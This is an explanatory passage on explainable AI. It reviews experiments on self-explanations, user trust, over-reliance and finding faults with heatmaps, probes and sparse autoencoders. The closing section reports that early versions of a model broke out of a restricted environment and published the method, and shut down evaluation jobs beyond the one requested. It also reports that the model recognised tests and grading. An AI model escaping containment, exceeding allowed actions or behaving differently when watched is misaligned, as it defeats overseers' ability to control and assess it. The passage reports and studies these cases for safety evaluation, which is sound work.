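If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Explanations from all 18 models tested helped, with gains between 11% and 37%. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

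Randomness in the answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, always predicting the most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%.

A model's own explanations helped prediction only slightly more than other models' explanations did. When the researchers substituted explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer, the gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, leaving roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining difference is evidence against the claim by Herrewijnen and colleagues that models have no access to their own decision process. But most of the benefit seems to come from any sensible account of why someone would give that answer. A self-explanation can therefore be useful for prediction even if it describes little of the network's calculation.

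The predictors in this experiment were language models, which may use an explanation differently than people do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested human users as well, comparing their predictions before and after they read the explanations. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that study's results were also positive, but it covered a single domain and used questions written by a language model.

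## Confidence and trust in the people who use the network

Most users cannot delete pixels, retrain a network or randomise its weights to test whether an explanation is faithful, so they judge whether the reasons they are shown make sense to them. If the network's apparent reasons match their own, they gain confidence, as Ras and colleagues use the term in the 2020 version of their field guide.

The guide acknowledges that a network performs a fixed calculation and has no reasons in the human sense, so users can only compare their thinking with an interpretation of that calculation. It also recommends showing users the network's mistakes as well as its successes, so that they learn when not to rely on it. They cannot learn this from explanations that match their own reasoning, because a radiologist and a network, for example, may misread the same shadow in the same way.

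Users' confidence in a network differs from the probability the network assigns to its output and from users' confidence in their own decisions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) measured the last of these. Participants who received AI advice felt slightly surer of their decisions than those who didn't, but adding explanations to the advice made no detectable difference.

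### Scoring the match against human annotations

To put a number on the match, researchers ask people to mark the parts of an input that justify the correct answer. They then measure how far these overlap with the parts that the explanation marks. If $H$ is the set of words that people marked and $E$ is the set in the explanation, a common score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E| + |H|}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Take the review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb", which is positive overall. Suppose an annotator marks "acting is superb" and the explanation marks "drags" and "superb". They share one word, so the score is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

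The network may have used "drags" because reviewers in its training data who complained about the plot often went on to praise something else. An explanation that marks "drags" would then be faithful, but it would get a lower score for doing so. The score therefore measures plausibility, since an explanation that marks "acting is superb" gets a perfect score whatever the network did.

The problem is worse when the network makes a mistake. If it labels the review negative because of "drags", a faithful explanation marks "drags" and scores zero, since the annotator marked evidence for the correct answer. Yet this is when a user most needs to see what went wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human annotations from tests of faithfulness. They also mention systems in which a separate component learns from human examples to write explanations. Its text can be very convincing, with no guarantee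 that it reflects the network's calculation.

Unfaithful explanations can still help people judge when to trust a network. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights content words when it is right and punctuation when it is wrong. Nobody could build exactly this system without already having the right answers. A weaker version is realistic, though, because users' decisions will improve if the explanations look even slightly more plausible when the network is right.

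### What it means to trust a network

Ras and colleagues take trusting a network to mean no longer checking its decisions. They treat accuracy on test data as a direct measure of trust, so a perfect score would justify full trust and a lower score proportionally less.

Lipton had already objected that basing trust on test scores leaves explanations with nothing to add. The guide partly avoids this objection by noting that test scores can mislead, since the test data may not resemble real use and conditions may change over time. It recommends watching the network's outputs and internal processing over a long period, which explanations could help with.

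*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a yes-or-no model that is right only half the time, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. Suppose a credit model classifies 90% of salaried applicants correctly but only 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who knows the pattern can follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. The officer now has good reason to trust the model in half the cases, even though its accuracy has not changed. On this account, users need a way to tell the cases the model gets right from those it gets wrong, which an average score cannot give them.

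Jacovi, Miller and colleagues define trust using contracts, which are stated expectations such as "this model does not discriminate by race". A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can and accept the risk that it will not. Trust therefore can't be measured when nothing is at stake. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven text datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations, and judged that only two or three involved both real effort for the user and a serious consequence if the answer was wrong. Asking people whether they trust a classifier of film reviews therefore reveals little about how they would treat a medical one.

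A model is trustworthy if it can keep the contract, whatever anyone believes about it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust alongside principles of AI ethics, and found that many used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. It also found that 108 of the papers discussed transparency and explainability, often assuming that these build trust. Where the papers gave evidence for that assumption, it was unclear.

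Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a well-funded company builds an accurate model and also gives it an elegant interface. Users who trust the model because of the interface are right about its accuracy, but only by luck, and they would have trusted a bad model in the same packaging. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues propose a test for this:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
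2. Change how trustworthy it is, for example by damaging it or by replacing its answers with correct ones.
3. Measure trust again.

If trust hardly changes, it was mostly unwarranted. A project in Vienna might well have failed this test. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes how residents there helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of its data and methods, but they trusted it mainly because researchers had built it rather than a for-profit company.

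Warranted trust is *extrinsic* if it comes from a model's record, as with a doctor who has made many correct diagnoses, and *intrinsic* if the user understands the model's true reasoning and agrees with it. Intrinsic trust resembles confidence as the field guide defines it, but also requires the explanation to be faithful. The user also needs some idea of what good reasoning would look like, so a patient who knows nothing about diagnosing heart disease gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest decision tree.

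A good explanation can sometimes reduce trust. *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning* (Hall, Gill and Schmidt, 2019) gives the example of a model that predicts which credit card customers will default. Attribution scores and an analysis of the model's errors showed that it relied too heavily on each customer's most recent payment, and it often failed to predict defaults by people who had just paid on time. The paper concludes that the model was explainable but probably not trustworthy. Conversely, banks trusted neural networks to detect fraud for years because they worked well, although nobody could explain them.

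### Over-reliance and under-reliance

How people act on a network's advice matters more than how they feel about it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. People rely on a network appropriately when they do neither.

Imagine that a network gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them. Rejecting its advice means choosing the opposite answer, so anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the question right. One group of people sees only the advice, while another also sees explanations:

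| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 8 | 18 |
| All advice accepted (of 100) | 68 | 82 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 + 12 = 72 | 64 + 2 = 66 |

The explanations reduce under-reliance from 25% of the right advice (20 of 80) to 20% (16 of 80). But they raise over-reliance from 40% of the wrong advice to 90%. People follow the network more and make worse decisions. In general, if explanations lead people to accept $\Delta R$ more pieces of right advice and $\Delta W$ more pieces of wrong advice, the number of correct decisions changes by

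$$\Delta R - \Delta W$$

which is 4 − 10 = −6 here. A researcher who measured trust by how often people accept the advice would report a success.

A researcher who tested only correct advice would see only that acceptance of it rose from 60 to 64. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation, because all the diagnostic advice in its experiment was correct. The researchers acknowledge that real algorithms make mistakes and that people's performance could suffer when they do.

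In the example, someone who accepted all the advice without reading the questions would be right 80 times, more often than either group. When a network is much better than the people it advises, anything that persuades them to follow its advice, even a meaningless explanation, will improve their decisions.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that much of the favourable evidence came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than people using it. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had the same pattern. People misjudged prices by an average of $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, while the model alone was off by $200,000. People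 with AI did not do better than the AI alone in any of the eight studies that Bansal and colleagues listed.

### Experiments with more evenly matched partners

If people and the AI are about equally accurate, people gain little by copying it and have to work out when it is right. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) set up such a task, in which online workers predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and how common that income was among people with each attribute. For each of 40 people, they made their own prediction, then saw information from an AI model and chose between its prediction and theirs. They earned five cents for a right answer and lost two for a wrong one.

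In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the model's estimate of its chance of being right. When the estimate was above 80%, they chose the model's prediction more often than participants who did not see the estimate. When it was below 60%, they seemed to choose the prediction less often. The estimates therefore helped people trust the model in the right cases.

The participants' decisions were no more accurate, however. On their own, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model. They knew when to doubt the model, but the cases in which it was unsure were also hard for people, so their own judgment was no better.

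In the second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction, instead of the estimate. Zhang and colleagues hoped that no bar would stand out in uncertain cases, which would warn participants. But participants followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low, as did people who saw only the prediction. This is weak evidence against explanations. The experiment compared only nine participants with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

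Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger study with 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, close to what people achieved alone. On the reviews, workers received an extra bonus only if they were right more than 90% of the time, so they could not earn it by copying the AI.

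One group worked without help. A second saw the AI's answer and its estimated chance of being right. The other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, and others also supported the next most likely one. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

Working with the AI made people more accurate. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%, but people who saw the AI's answers and confidence estimates were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights for the AI's answer changed this to 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. The results for the other two tasks were similar. Even highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand didn't significantly improve accuracy on the reviews, so flaws in automatic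 explanations cannot fully explain why highlights didn't help.

Explanations for the AI's answer often made people more accurate when the AI was right. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people less accurate when it was wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the averages.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the argument for the other answer only when the AI was unsure. As intended, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate overall. As in the income task, people had to find the right answer themselves as well as doubt the AI at the right moment.

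### Doctors and biased advice

Doctors have more expertise than online workers judging beer reviews, and their mistakes can harm patients. Regulators have hoped that doctors would notice when an AI model relies on the wrong things. A 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw a model's ratings, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that the model had used.

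Some of the models were reasonably accurate, while the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The bias was visible in its heatmaps, which highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without any model. The models changed it as follows:

| | No heatmap | With heatmap |
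|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy by about two points, which could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a benefit of about seven points to a further loss of almost three, and even a seven-point benefit would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the model. Unlike the highlights in the beer reviews, the heatmaps did not seem to make bad advice more persuasive.

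This is the reverse of Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, in which meaningless highlights led to good decisions. In this study, the highlights revealed the model's real fault but did not prevent bad decisions. The heatmap did not match how a clinician would diagnose pneumonia, so by the field guide's definition it should have lowered the clinicians' confidence. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians have to understand the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For example, a clinician who takes bright patches over the collarbones for a technical quirk will not conclude that the model is estimating the patient's age.

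Other experiments with doctors also found that explanations added little beyond the AI's advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions in sequence. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

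In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients shown on a computer. An AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation of which features had mattered did not increase the influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions. This is a problem for research that measures trust by questionnaire, because what people say about explanations may not reflect how they use them.

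### When explanations did help

The clearest success comes from a factory experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Workers at a Siemens plant looked for defects, such as missing components, in 200 images of electronic products. All the workers saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, and a random half also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

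| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers who saw heatmaps followed more of the AI's right advice and overruled more of its wrong advice than those who didn't. Almost three-quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Workers spent about five seconds on each image with or without a heatmap.

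The radiologists' results were more mixed. With heatmaps, they followed correct advice more often, but they also accepted 49.2% of the wrong advice, up from 42.3%. Their accuracy rose because the first effect outweighed the second. With a less accurate AI, the same change in behaviour could have lowered their accuracy, as in the example of the 100 questions.

The difference is probably due to how easily people could check the advice. A worker can compare the area a heatmap highlights on a circuit board with the faultless product and see at once whether a component is missing, but a radiologist looking at a highlighted area still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion.

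One result from Bansal and colleagues fits this account. When the AI was wrong, explaining its answer improved accuracy only on the book review task, by about 5% compared with showing only its estimated chance of being right. People working alone correctly judged most of the reviews that the AI got wrong, so people working with the AI may have noticed its errors early and become more careful.

If this is why the heatmaps helped in the factory, they did not have to be faithful to what the network computed. A heatmap from a separate program that was good at finding defects might have helped just as much. Such a heatmap would be good enough for the factory but useless to an engineer who wants to know why the network overlooks a certain defect.

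### Pooling the experiments

Experiments differ so much in their tasks and participants that several researchers have combined their results statistically. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This is reliably above zero but small, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). Two-thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The correlation doesn't show whether the extra trust was warranted, because it would also rise if people trusted a bad model more when it was explained.

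Meta-analyses of performance avoid this problem. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 and expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread between individuals. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into questions such as how to divide the work between people and AI.

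What did matter was which partner was better to begin with. They illustrate this with two tasks from an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AIs:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to follow the AI. If so, the people who most need help deciding whether to accept the AI's advice are the least able to judge the explanations for it.

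In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, this time only those with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The overall results from 420 papers were similar, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 compared with the better partner. But this time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone ($p = 0.002$).

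One possible reason is that a written explanation from a language model is easier to use than a heatmap. But the result is a correlation, and experiments with explanations may also have differed in their tasks or participants. The researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they regard these findings as ideas for future experiments.

Even if the explanations caused the improvement, people may have become better at telling right advice from wrong, or they may just have followed the AI more often. Following it more often raises accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are and lowers it on cases the AI handles badly. To find out which happened, experimenters have to include wrong advice and report separately how often people accept it.

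## Safety and the search for faults in a network

The factory workers and radiologists in the previous section used explanations to judge one output at a time. Engineers also use explanations to look for faults in the network itself, preferably before the network can harm anyone.

In the 2020 version of their field guide, Ras and colleagues set four requirements for networks whose decisions affect people's lives, their wealth or public policy. A safe network should:

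- operate consistently and as expected;
- use cues in its input to guard against choices that could harm the user or society;
- be highly reliable in exceptional conditions as well as normal ones;
- give the user feedback on how the operating conditions influence its decisions.

Only the last requirement is for an explanation. Engineers can check consistency and reliability by running the network and counting its errors, and guarding against harmful choices requires a mechanism, such as one that passes unusual cases to a person. Explanations can help with the other requirements indirectly, by revealing faults that the tests miss. The boiler alarm from earlier sections measures the difference between two thermometers' readings. If engineers test it by breaking one thermometer at a time, it passes every test. But anyone who reads the formula can see that if both thermometers read 20 degrees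 too low, the difference is still zero and the alarm stays silent.

*Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, a 2020 paper of advice for researchers, describes model debugging as a use of explanations by developers, who look for flaws in the algorithm or the training data that they can then fix. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 53% of respondents named debugging as a goal. The work goes roughly like this:

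1. Suspect a fault, or at least decide which inputs to examine.
2. Produce explanations for those inputs.
3. Read them and look for anything the network should not be using.
4. Change the data or the model.
5. Test again, on inputs where the suspected cue is missing or misleading.

An ordinary test set is not enough for the last step, because it usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains the same false cues. The first step is harder, because engineers may have to find a fault that nobody suspects.

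### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler model that adds up weighted features. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

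The researchers also tried a method that learns readable if-then rules. One rule was that asthma *lowers* the risk of dying from pneumonia. This error, which Lipton used as an example, arose because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care.

The researchers had seen this pattern only in the rules, but they concluded that the neural networks must have learned it too, because they had trained on the same kind of data. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they did not know what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have rated them as low risk and recommended against admitting them. The project therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let the researchers correct it by changing one weight.

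Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that combined the usual curves with a few terms for pairs of features. Trained and tested on 14,199 patients, it scored 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 of logistic regression, and it again rated asthma as protective. This time the pattern appeared in a graph that an expert could delete or redraw. Other graphs showed a lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that these effects appear whatever kind of model one fits. In pneumonia data from 1989, a history of chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30% and asthma by 20%.

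The researchers could find the fault without suspecting asthma in advance because they could read the model and knew enough medicine to see that the rule was absurd. They might well have missed a false rule that sounded reasonable. More testing on the same hospitals' patients would not have exposed the fault, because those patients received the same treatment and the rule predicted their deaths correctly. Caruana (2022) points out in lecture slides that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under usual care. It becomes faulty when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

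### The watermark

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two image classifiers trained on the same public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses very accurately.

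The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels. For one photograph, the neural network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the older model's marked the lower left corner, where a small tag named the picture's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

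A heatmap alone could have been misleading, so the researchers edited the photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Researchers call this kind of behaviour a Clever Hans effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces the name to a horse that seemed to understand language but was watching the questioner's face.

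Finding the watermark did not require prior suspicion either, but the circumstances were favourable. The watermark was visible and far from the horse, so a heatmap could highlight it, and the researchers had a second model for comparison.

The deep network had a different fault. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of photographs that were not square. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories. They found it only with an algorithm that groups similar heatmaps, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For horses, the algorithm had separated the older model's heatmaps into four groups. One marked horses and riders, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment,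 and two marked the tags, in upright and in wide photographs. For aeroplanes, one group of the deep network's heatmaps marked the borders. When the researchers then changed the padding, it had a strong effect on the network's output.

### Planting faults on purpose

Success stories don't show how often a method fails, because undiscovered faults go unreported. Researchers can measure the failure rate by planting faults themselves. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for a shared collection of deliberately faulty models, because results from existing tests may not hold in real use.

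In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures that showed every bird in front of the same sky and every dog in front of the same bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly with no animal in the picture. Heatmaps from the attribution methods they tested emphasised the background.

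The heatmaps were much less useful for finding another fault, wrong labels in the training data. The researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared heatmaps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and the other with a wrong label. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so someone reading the heatmaps would probably not spot the wrong labels.

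They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heatmaps from one of three methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3. For a model trained with wrong labels, they were 1, 2 and 1, but most testers said they rejected it because of its wrong predictions. For the model that relied on backgrounds, the ratings were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that its heatmaps marked the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway.

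Explanations matter most in this last case, because a network that relies on backgrounds gives correct answers as long as the backgrounds fit. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people know what dogs look like, and testers might pay more attention to explanations in a task where they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

#### When nobody says what to look for

In that first study, the researchers knew where the false cue was when they evaluated the heatmaps, but an engineer checking a hospital's model would not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the cue is unknown. In one task, a network estimated children's stage of development from X-rays of their hands, and the researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child before puberty. Other versions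 used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead.

To make sure that a network $f$ had learned to associate the cue with the class $j$, they computed a score:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

The score is the share of images the network places outside class $j$ that it moves into $j$ when the cue is added. A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

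The heatmaps could easily lead an engineer who already suspects the tag to reject a sound network. On tagged hand X-rays, the faulty network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map that marks only the tag, while the sound network's maps scored 0.56 even though that network ignored the tag.

Whether someone who does not know about the tag can discover the fault depends on which images they examine, because a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag cannot mark one. On such images, the gradient maps of the faulty and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37, which the researchers' scale treats as weak, so the fault did affect the maps. But an engineer usually has no sound network to compare with, and a difference between the maps would not identify the tag as the cause. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

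The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, as before. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Only some participants knew about the possible false cues. The study included heatmaps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how strongly a concept, such as "hospital tag", pushes a network towards a label. The user must supply examples of the concept. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

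| Median rating | Sound model, cues unknown | Sound model, cues known | Faulty model, cues unknown | Faulty model, cues known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who did not know about the false cues slightly more wary of the faulty model, lowering its median rating from 4 to 3, but these people still did not reject it. Training-point ranking made them just as wary of the sound model. The only group that rejected the faulty model had been warned about false cues and used concept activation, which works only if someone has thought of the right concept.

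*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation. A person may not notice a difference between the explanations of a sound network and a faulty one, even if an algorithm can detect it. Lapuschkin's team had this problem with the aeroplanes until the algorithm grouped the heatmaps.

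#### Highlighted inputs that are not faults

Engineers can also misread an accurate explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give an example with suppressor variables, the inputs that help a model only by cancelling noise. Suppose a measurement $x_1$ mixes the quantity $y$ that the model should predict with unrelated noise $x_2$:

$$x_1 = y - x_2$$

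The best prediction is then $x_1 + x_2$, which gives the noise the same weight as the measurement. Similarly, a disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a good model might use age to correct for this. An engineer who saw age highlighted might mistake this for a fault, remove age from the model, and make the predictions worse.

Editing the input settled the question for the watermark, but here it is not enough. If the engineer changes only the patient's age and the output changes, this confirms that the model uses age. Deciding whether that is a fault requires knowing how the data came about, as with the asthma patients. Haufe and colleagues conclude that popular attribution methods are unreliable for diagnosing faults in models and data. They mention the watermark as a case where explanations helped, but there the researchers had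 also tested their suspicion by cutting and pasting.

### Probes and assertions

Some debugging tools, such as probes, do not require anyone to read an explanation. A probe is the kind of classifier that did well in the comparisons with sparse autoencoders. If it can predict a property from one part of a network's activity, information about that property is present there. The field guide describes a variant called a neural stethoscope, a small branch attached to one of the network's layers. Researchers tested it on a network that judges from a picture whether a tower of blocks will stay up. They could use the branch only to measure what the layer contained, or use its errors to train the main network to strengthen or suppress that information. A successful probe alone does not prove that there is a fault, because it can find information that the network does not use.

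A model assertion is a rule that a program checks against the network's recent inputs and outputs. For a network that detects cars in video, one rule might be that a car must not vanish in one frame and reappear in the next. Engineers can use violations to correct outputs while the network is running or to choose new training examples. Assertions are therefore a direct way to meet the field guide's requirement that a network guard against harmful choices.

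An assertion that a record of asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk would have caught the fault in all the pneumonia models, including the neural networks nobody could interpret. But someone would have had to think of asthma first. Probes are limited in the same way, because they detect only properties that engineers have already named.

### Looking inside language models before release

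Sparse autoencoders partly avoid this limitation, because people name the features after training instead of choosing them beforehand. Anthropic now uses them to assess new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, devotes about 32 pages to the model's internal activity. The company gave the model only to selected partners because of the model's hacking skills. It also held a 24-hour safety review, its first of this kind, before letting employees use an early version widely.

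According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, then used gradients to find the features that contributed most to an action. These features had labels including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

The results of ordinary behavioural testing were mostly favourable. The same author's *Overview* reports that destructive actions fell to 0.8%, from 25% two generations earlier, and that Anthropic judged the model its best-aligned so far on essentially every measure. But early versions had occasionally done alarming things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes one that broke out of a restricted environment and then published the method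 on public websites. Another, which was supposed to stop a single evaluation job, also shut down others.

These incidents were visible in the model's behavior, and the internal analysis added evidence about how the model was processing them. *Section 4a* of the summary reports that features for rule violation, concealment and manipulation were active during such actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of them. In June, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a later model, Claude Mythos 5, which it says was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive. If that is right, the actions were not simple misunderstandings, and clearer instructions may not be enough to prevent them.

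Internal analysis also found signs that a model suspected it was being tested, which behavioural tests are badly placed to detect. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, according to a passage of its system card quoted in jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's *claude mythos preview*. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of this awareness and checked whether the model's behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. This resembles cutting the tag out of the horse photographs. If a model behaves worse when it can no longer recognise the test, its ordinary scores are too favourable.

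The June assessment tested for a related problem, the model's awareness of being graded during training. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the card, the rate was about 24% in coding exercises where the risk of gaming the grader was high. The model almost never wrote about this awareness. It affected how the model presented its work, for instance by adding hedges, but not the code itself.

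The planted-fault experiments help to identify weaknesses in these analyses. Nobody planted the faults in Mythos Preview, so nobody knows how many the autoencoder missed. False alarms are also possible, because a feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might respond to the *topic* of suspicion, which is common in computer security work. Adebayo's experiments produced a similar false alarm when heatmaps for a fault-free network marked a tag that the network did not use. Anthropic both built the model and chose which incidents to analyse, so outsiders have little to check the results against. The company also warns that its current methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems.

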